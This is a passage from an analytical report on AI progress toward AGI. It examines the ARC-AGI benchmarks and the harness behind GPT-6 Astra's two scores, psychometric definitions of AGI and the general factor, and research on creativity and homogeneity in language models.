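Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests built on this idea. ARC Prize defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This report instead defines AGI by what a system can do. A system that learned as readily as a person could meet ARC Prize's definition before it had learned to write a decent story. A system that did nearly every human task would fail it if it had needed vastly more training examples than any person sees.

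### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The first version of Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company's research lab, describes grids of at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from two to six example pairs of grids and apply to a new grid. In every pair, the rule has turned the first grid into the second. For example, the rule may make shapes fall as if pulled by gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. Vocabulary and factual knowledge hardly help, since the puzzles need only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

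ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format of the first version but uses harder rules, often several at once. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 18 per cent of it that year. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent on it and 97.5 per cent on the first version, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, which object it controls or how to win. It has to find out by trying things, and each new level combines these discoveries into a harder problem. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 of the 135 games are public, 55 are semi-private games that the organisers use for their own tests, and 55 are private games for a competition.

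The score for a level depends on how many actions the player took compared with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. A player who takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalises trying moves at random until something works. Later levels also carry more weight. If a game has three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a player who matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25 per cent. The final score is the average over all games, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

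ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but it kept a game if as few as two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the selection rule makes an average well below 100 per cent likely.

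The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has also changed. At launch it was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September ARC Prize was using the median among players who had completed the level, which is easier to match, so launch scores are not strictly comparable with later ones.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-3 score (per cent) |
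|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | March | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | By July | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Standard harness | September | 62.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), Provider Adapter harness | September | 99.9 |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day. The model and the 55 semi-private games were the same, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls how much information the model can retain between moves.

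OpenAI had already seen how much this matters when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and kept only its past moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising older material instead of dropping it, which it calls compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

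ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness gives Astra these same two features. Its Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons privately before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
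|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The technology news site TNW observed in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped Astra more than increasing its reasoning effort did. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less and were about 3.7 times as fast on the games that Astra solved both ways.

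TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times Sol's score.

Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. A neutral harness makes sense for ranking companies' models, but the Provider Adapter seems at least as fair for comparing a model with people, because the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move.

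Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 per cent in October 2026. In November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100. The table does not name the harness, but it was probably the Provider Adapter, because the figures are so close to Astra's higher score.

### Efficiency, practice and price

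With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. It found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, the model generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes on objects, rules and planned moves in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it played.

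This result matters more than the score, because Chollet's definition is about efficiency. But actions are only one measure of efficiency. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Practice is harder to account for. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. There is no proof that it did, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes suggestive evidence from Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar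 way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzle games. If that is the explanation, part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 reflects skill in Chollet's sense, which ARC Prize did not design the test to measure.

The older puzzles have the same weakness. Cognizant's model has 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and its makers trained it only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 test after just over four hours on a single graphics processor, but only about 17 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. It cannot hold a conversation or add up a bill. A high score on a puzzle test is evidence of general ability only if the system did not specialise in such puzzles.

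The leading models are not specialists of that sort. Their progress on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain as recall of stored answers, since the organisers keep the test games secret, so it counts against the view that AI can only repeat what it has practised. But it is weak evidence about creativity or wisdom, because the tasks, though unfamiliar, are checkable, and a program decides whether a player has won. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

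### Ten abilities and one score

A broader approach is to test a model on everything that psychologists count as part of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which is slightly more than people in general can do. Gary Marcus, who said in 2022 that AGI was far from imminent, co-wrote the paper.

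Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so a score of 100 per cent means AGI. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing over a century of mental test results, and most of the main intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now draw on it.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
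|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, clear and well-organised prose | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating words, sounds or images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new facts, events and procedures | 0 | 0 |
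| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, searching, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The equal weights were chosen to reward breadth, and the theory does not require them. Giving reasoning more weight than reaction time would produce a different total from the same results. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is also dated. The model came out in August 2025, and models have since gone from below 1 per cent to nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3, so the score is a poor guide to AI in late 2026.

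Creativity is not one of the ten abilities, but parts of it appear under memory retrieval. The retrieval tests include listing ideas on a theme, finding several solutions to a practical problem, and thinking of different ways to express something. Psychologists use similar tasks to measure creative potential, but here they mainly measure how quickly and easily a model produces ideas, so it could do well with many dull ones. The writing tests measure clarity, organisation and good sentences, which a competent memo can have as well as a good story. The description of auditory processing mentions working creatively with sounds, but its musical test measures judgement.

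Wisdom is not among the items. The closest are common sense, planning, knowledge of social science and "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what other people think or want). A good adviser needs all of these, but someone can have them and still give bad advice.

A system could therefore score 100 per cent without writing anything original or giving sound advice in a family quarrel. If this is a good definition of AGI, premise 3 is largely false. The objection that the list leaves out things well-educated adults do, such as giving advice and telling stories, has some force. However, Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately kept to core abilities, and creativity and wisdom may largely be combinations of these. If so, an objector would have to show that a system with all ten abilities still lacks something.

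The pattern of progress also fits the objection poorly. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores for reading and writing rose to full marks along with mathematics, while long-term memory storage stayed at zero. Memory is easy to check, for example by testing whether a model remembers on Friday what it heard on Monday. The division between checkable and open-ended tasks therefore does not explain this gap, the largest in the table.

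### Averages that hide gaps

Adding up points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objected that the abilities behind general intelligence depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires long-term memory, so a complete failure in one ability should limit the whole system. He cited engineering, where the weakest component often sets the limit, and evidence that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to have trouble functioning.

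Suppose a system scores 90 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10, or 81 per cent, which seems close to AGI. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Because one score is 0, the product is 0, and so is the geometric mean.

Both are special cases of the generalised mean. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

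When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati saw no reason to settle on a single value, so he calculated the mean for values of *p* from −1 to 1 and averaged the results. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7. (He used a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, one point more than the table above.)

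The 24 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati treated scores of zero. The calculation does not work with zeros, so he replaced them with one millionth. In the example with nine scores of 90 per cent, this raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 23 per cent. If he had used 1 per cent instead, GPT-5's adjusted score would have been about 36 per cent. No existing memory test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from one of one hundredth, so the exact figure means little. With either value, the two models stay in the same order and GPT-5's abilities still appear very uneven.

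Fourati also argued that his figure fits other evidence better, because GPT-5 scored between about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. That match ended within a year, as leading models passed 90 per cent. They could do so without any lasting memory, because each puzzle can be solved independently of the others.

Fourati's principle is more persuasive than his number, but it has exceptions. Henry Molaison, an American patient whom brain surgery in 1953 left unable to form lasting new memories, still scored above average on intelligence tests, and few people would say he had no general intelligence. Yet he could not live independently, which is the sort of limitation Fourati has in mind. Whether a gap in one ability makes a system fail depends on what the system has to do.

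The choice of mean also affects how much creativity and wisdom count. If they were added to the ten abilities and a system scored zero on both, the arithmetic mean would fall by a sixth, while the geometric mean would fall to zero. Under Premise 3, in effect, no other strength can make up for a lack of either. That seems right for some work, such as running a school, but much less plausible for proving theorems or keeping accounts, at least in the case of wisdom.

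### The general factor

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts a single general factor, usually written *g*, above its broad abilities. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, a finding that Fourati calls pervasive. *g* is a statistical summary of this tendency.

To extract it, a researcher gives many people the same set of tests and calculates the correlation between each pair, a number that is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The simplest model assumes that each test score is made up of two parts:

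score = loading × *g* + a part specific to that test

If *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between two of them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose mathematics and reading correlate at 0.72, mathematics and memory at 0.54, and reading and memory at 0.48. Loadings of 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for reading and 0.6 for memory reproduce all three correlations. The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences in its scores that *g* accounts for, which here is 81 per cent for mathematics but only 36 per cent for memory. With more tests the fit is never perfect, so software finds the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations.

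Researchers have done the same with language models in place of people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on it, with diminishing returns. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the scores better than one.

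Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found a dominant general dimension in its analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It jokingly used "Claudiness" for a smaller dimension on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models high in Claudiness were relatively good at tasks that need many independent steps and relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

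A model that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on others. This correlation doesn't establish that models have one underlying ability, or that raising it would raise everything, including creativity and wisdom. A rich sports club tends to have better swimmers and better fencers than a poor one because it can pay for good coaches in both sports, not because swimming practice improves fencing. Likewise, a company with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, mathematics and code, and that model would beat smaller ones at everything even if each skill were separate from the rest. Many of the models in large samples are also modified copies of the same few originals, so they are far from independent cases.

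ARC Prize's results show that a model can do well on two correlated tests and poorly on a third. Among the 13 models it listed between 7 October and 20 November 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which both use static puzzles, have a correlation of about 0.89. One of these models, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games that a player has to explore.

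To find out whether skills have a common basis, researchers have to change one and measure the others. Huan and colleagues did this by training a model only on mathematics. Their results suggest that both explanations are partly right, since some gains carried over to other skills and others hardly did. The general factor is also hard to apply to premise 4, because the usual benchmarks have answer keys. A factor extracted from them shows how checkable abilities vary together, but not how closely the quality of stories or advice would track those abilities.

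### Learning that lasts

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero for long-term memory storage because companies normally stop adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it. Anything a user tells the model after that goes into its context window, the stretch of text it can read at one time, and the model loses that text when the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues tested for lasting memory, such as recalling the gist of a story later, remembering a procedure by name, or applying a user's correction in future without a reminder.

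Astra's two scores show how much memory helps, even when it lasts for only a single game. Most people would play better a week later because of what they learned the first time, but the scores do not measure whether a model would.

Software can make a model's learning last by saving it outside the model, as notes from one conversation that are inserted into the next. These notes can include code. In a separate setup that let Astra run its own code, it built a pathfinding program for a maze game, then added others for combat and moving guards. A later session could reuse such programs. But notes hold only what a model has managed to put into words or code. They leave out the unstated know-how that Dreyfus stressed, the kind a person needs to play the violin and can't get just from reading about it.

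The alternative is continual learning, in which a model's parameters keep changing as it gains experience. The main difficulty is that new training can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, the model that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation got worse at several tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning avoided that damage, but ordinary conversations rarely come with the scores it needs. A company would also have to retest the model whenever it changed and make sure that what it learned from one customer did not reach another.

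Lasting memory matters particularly for wisdom, because people are thought to become wiser by living with the results of their decisions, sometimes for years. A model that gives advice on a family quarrel usually receives no information about the outcome, and would not retain it if it did. Unlike any person, though, it starts with written accounts of a vast number of other people's quarrels and regrets. Tests of its advice can help show how far these accounts can replace direct experience.

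## Creativity in ideas and writing

Psychologists have tested people's creativity for decades, and researchers now give language models the same tests. The results bear directly on premise 2, that AI has improved little on broad skills, but they are hard to interpret because creativity has several definitions and stories can't be graded against an answer key.

### Novelty, value and Boden's three kinds

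Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is both novel and appropriate, meaning useful for the purpose at hand. By this definition, a teapot made of ice isn't creative because it would melt, and neither is an ordinary teapot, which isn't novel. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites the philosopher Margaret Boden for a third condition, that the idea is surprising.

Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at a creative idea. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a metaphor does. The second is to explore an existing style or set of rules for something nobody has found yet, as a composer does when writing a new fugue. The third is to transform the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries.

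Sceptics mostly doubt that models can transform the space of possible ideas. Carichon and colleagues cite an argument by Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi that language models recombine and extend existing knowledge but cannot redefine that space, because their training ties them to patterns in existing text. The same two researchers later took a more qualified position in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026). They say that a model's output can arguably be as creative as a person's if one looks only at the product, but that the conclusion reverses if one looks at the process and the creator. Premise 2 is about what AI can do, so the product matters more here.

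### Two tests and a measure of distance

Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. In the Alternate Uses Task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s, people list unusual uses for a common object such as a shoe or a hammer. In the Divergent Association Task, which Jay Olson and colleagues published in 2021, people write down ten nouns as different from each other as possible. A program, rather than a human judge, scores the first seven valid words by how far apart their meanings are.

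To do this, the program looks up an embedding for each word, a list of numbers that a neural network has learned from the way people use the word. Words with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the two embeddings.

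Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "cat" is (4, 3), "dog" is (3, 4) and "justice" is (−3, 4), so each has length 5. For "cat" and "dog", the sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, so the distance is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04. For "cat" and "justice", the sum is −12 + 12 = 0, so the distance is 1. For "dog" and "justice", the distance is 0.72. The test score is 100 times the average distance, or about 59 here. With seven words, the program averages over all 21 pairs.

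The same formula works for whole sentences and stories, and most of the research on whether models repeat each other depends on it.

### Average people and exceptional people

Models did well on these tests early. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 outscored 96 per cent of people on the Divergent Association Task when it always picked the most probable next word.

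Larger comparisons were less favorable to AI. *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Olson and others, 2024) used results from 100,000 people. Models such as GPT-4 scored above the average person but well below highly creative people, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) used the same test with 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, and people scored slightly higher on average, according to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the study, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also found more people than models among the very highest scores. Models scored lower when told to answer as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie would.

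The studies disagree about the average partly because they used different models, instructions and groups of people. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists many such comparisons, some favouring people and others favouring AI, and criticises some of them for relying on paid online participants or very few model responses. The results also depend on the scoring method. In one listed study, people and models interpreted ambiguous figures. The models' interpretations were further apart in meaning, but raters found the people's more creative.

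The studies' results are more consistent at the top of the range. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared models with ordinary Americans and professional actors on word association. Leading models matched the ordinary group, and the actors scored higher than both. The best person scored 0.85, slightly above the best model's 0.83, while the lowest scores were 0.35 for people and 0.69 for models.

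Models lead the average person even more clearly in combining ideas, Boden's first kind of creativity. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), people produced a valid analogy 33 per cent of the time and models 53 per cent. For factual associations, the figures were 22 and 59 per cent. But models mostly linked named people and places through facts such as who wrote what, while people drew on everyday objects and feelings. A test that accepts only factually correct links favours whoever knows more facts, so some of this lead probably comes from knowledge.

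### A random word generator beats every model

According to the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?*, Olson hoped his task could give companies a robust way to check their claims about creative models. But in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) found that a program picking nouns at random from a dictionary database scored at least as well as every family of models they tested, at every setting. Most models also scored higher when told to maximise their score on the test, which they evidently had information about, than when given the ordinary instructions.

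The test still has some use for people, since their scores on it correlate with their scores on older creativity tests, perhaps because people find it hard to get away from their own associations. A computer can avoid associations by picking words at random, so the same score doesn't show that it has the same ability. The test also measures only novelty, not whether the words suit any purpose.

Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue. The model must still produce ten very different nouns, but each has to relate to a given word. For "unity", the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony". The program scores how much the answers differ from each other and how closely they relate to the cue. Smaller models often scored as the most creative on this test, while more advanced ones gave more fitting but less varied words. This lends some support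 to premise 2, since it suggests that general progress may have made models a little less inventive. But ten nouns are a very small sample of creative work.

### Fiction

Writing a story takes more than listing words, because the parts have to work together. Tutone and colleagues took 100 short stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories people had posted on Reddit, and had five models write another 100. Human raters, who did not know where the stories came from, gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 for creativity and the models' stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models were clearly ahead only on authenticity and elaboration, meaning richness of detail.

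Matching hobbyists on a web forum is a modest standard, and models have done worse against stronger competition. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which models wrote short stories fluently and in a complex style, but scored below people on novelty, surprise and variety, both in experts' judgement and on automatic measures.

The most informative expert comparison is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. They asked writers from graduate creative writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts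 preferred ChatGPT's passages, by a wide margin for fidelity to the style and a smaller one for quality of writing.

Imitating a known author is at best exploratory creativity in Boden's sense, and a 450-word piece is too short to need a plot. Still, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that this technology can't produce good prose. The flat style that experts disliked was apparently specific to the models as sold, and some extra training on suitable text removed it without any need for transfer from mathematics.

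### Programs as judges of creativity

Tutone and colleagues also had a language model rate the same 200 stories, and its ratings led to quite different conclusions from the human ratings. The table gives average scores out of 5.

| Quality | People on human stories | People on AI stories | Model on human stories | Model on AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
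| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

The model judge gave all 100 AI stories full marks for creativity. Such uniform scores would be useless as a training reward.

The model was also poor at ranking the human stories. Its ratings for creativity had a rank correlation of 0.23 with people's. Ignoring ties, this means that for two stories chosen at random, the model's ratings and people's would favour the same one about 61 or 62 per cent of the time. For surprise the correlation was 0.01, about what chance would produce. Simpler statistical measures did no better. One of them, the Creativity Index, had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity. People tended slightly to prefer stories that were more predictable to a language model, perhaps because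 unpredictable text is often confused.

Models judge short practical ideas more reliably. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, collected 1,103 ideas from people for problems such as saving water. Three trained human evaluators and six models rated every idea. The average model rating correlated at 0.50 with the average human rating, which means it accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the human ratings. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52. Because people wrote all the ideas, the models could not favour machine-written ones.

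Lyu and colleagues think the models apply narrower standards than people do. People judge creativity by at least 26 criteria, including a product's brand and whether it is fashionable, and on average the models treated only 17 as important. Ignoring the brand could make a model a better judge, but a model trained to score well with such judges would learn only part of what people mean by creative.

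For premise 2, this makes any claim that rests on automatic creativity scores doubtful, whichever side makes it.

### Do different models give the same answers?

A model can give good individual answers and still give nearly the same answer to everyone. Patel and colleagues mention that "ocean" appeared in more than 90 per cent of the models' word lists on the Divergent Association Task. Each list might score well, but someone reading a hundred of them would find them repetitive. Researchers call this similarity homogeneity, and they look for it both between the outputs of one model and between different models.

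Patel and colleagues at Duke University tested whether different companies' models are giving increasingly similar answers. They gave the Alternate Uses Task and 100 open-ended requests from real users to 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine periods by release date and, within each period, measured the cosine distance between different companies' answers to the same request. On alternate uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few models weren't responsible, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times, randomly choosing one model per company in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

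They conclude that models are becoming less creative, but their measurements do not establish this. The distance between models' answers does not measure how good or original a single answer is. If ten models all proposed the same brilliant use for a brick, the distance would be zero, and if they all wrote unrelated nonsense, it would be large.

The method has other weaknesses. Each model answered each request only once. The program also treated each model's whole list of uses as one text, so lists with similar length and layout might seem more alike even if their ideas differed. The researchers left checks on length for later. The small change on everyday requests is therefore weak evidence, but the fall on alternate uses is large enough to suggest a real change, particularly as that task asks for unexpected answers.

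### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known claim of homogeneity comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models for 50 metaphors each about time and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. On open-ended requests in general, one model's answers to the same request usually had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. (Similarity is 1 minus distance.)

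In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford reanalysed much of the data and objected, in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with answers to unrelated requests, whose similarity is typically about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will always be closer than that.

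Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter baseline, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas were different. In the original paper, 61 per cent of all same-request pairs did. That is two to three times the baseline rate, so the models' answers are still more similar than the baseline, but by much less than the first comparison implied.

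The reanalysis also rejected the two clusters, though not in a way that makes models look inventive. Of the original answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine, 90 per cent used a river and only 3 per cent a weaver. They collected new answers from 15 more recent models, and 80 per cent had a river. Some of those answers were lists of several metaphors. To summarise the variety, the researchers used the effective number of ideas,

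effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with idea *i*. Four equally common ideas give exactly 4, and the figure falls as one idea takes over. Among the answers that settled on one metaphor, it was 1.86.

None of this shows that people would do better. People have compared time to a river since the ancient Greeks, and those asked for a quick metaphor might well choose the same one. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online survey to find out, but they suspected that language models had written a majority of the supposedly human answers, so they did not use the answers as a baseline.

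### A comparison with human writers

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) provides a human baseline for a related task. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, asked 644 people to write metaphors for four experiences, such as sitting through a very boring class. Some people worked alone, some first got five suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some thought of their own metaphor before GPT-4o helped them explain it. To stop people from secretly using AI, the survey ended if they switched to another window twice.

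The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average embedding of the others in its group. Lower similarity means a more varied group.

| Group | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI helps with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions made the groups more alike, but help with the explanation hardly changed the variety of the metaphors themselves. Dong and Yakura then gave three models each writer's age, education, native language and other details, and asked them to answer as that person. Even the most homogeneous human group was more varied than any of these imitations. The most varied imitations, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.528 when the model wrote in the person's native language first and then translated.

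An independent panel of 351 people rated the human groups' metaphors. AI suggestions raised ratings of how apt the metaphors and explanations were. The suggestions raised novelty and surprise ratings only for native speakers, and mostly among the weakest metaphors. The help therefore improved poor work much more than the best work, which fits the word-test results.

The preprint has not been peer reviewed and covers only one kind of very short writing. The panel did not rate the imitations, so the study compares their variety with people's but not their quality. It also compares one model with hundreds of people. Anyone who had to write hundreds of metaphors about the same boring class would soon repeat himself, whatever personal details the researchers gave him. The comparison is fair for judging whether a model can replace a crowd, but less fair for judging whether a model is as creative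 as a person.

### Why the answers are so alike

Researchers have proposed several causes. Companies train their models on much of the same text, and some also train on the output of other companies' models. Preference training may reward safe answers, because a conventional reply is less likely to displease a rater. Sampling, the way the software picks each word, may also be a cause.

Sampling is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. Most software has a temperature setting, *T*, which replaces each word's probability *p* with *p*^(1/*T*) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and "thief" 0.2, these become 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2, and 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5. A high temperature makes every unlikely word more probable, including the wrong ones. When Dong and Yakura raised the temperature, variety increased but levelled off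 short of the human groups. GPT-4o mini passed that level at a temperature of 2, but about one word in seven was gibberish.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) tested when homogeneity appears in training, using two families of models whose makers had released a copy from each stage. Most of the similarity was already there after instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of helpful replies. Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks came later and added only a little. Preference training therefore can't be the main cause of homogeneity in these models, although it may still add to it.

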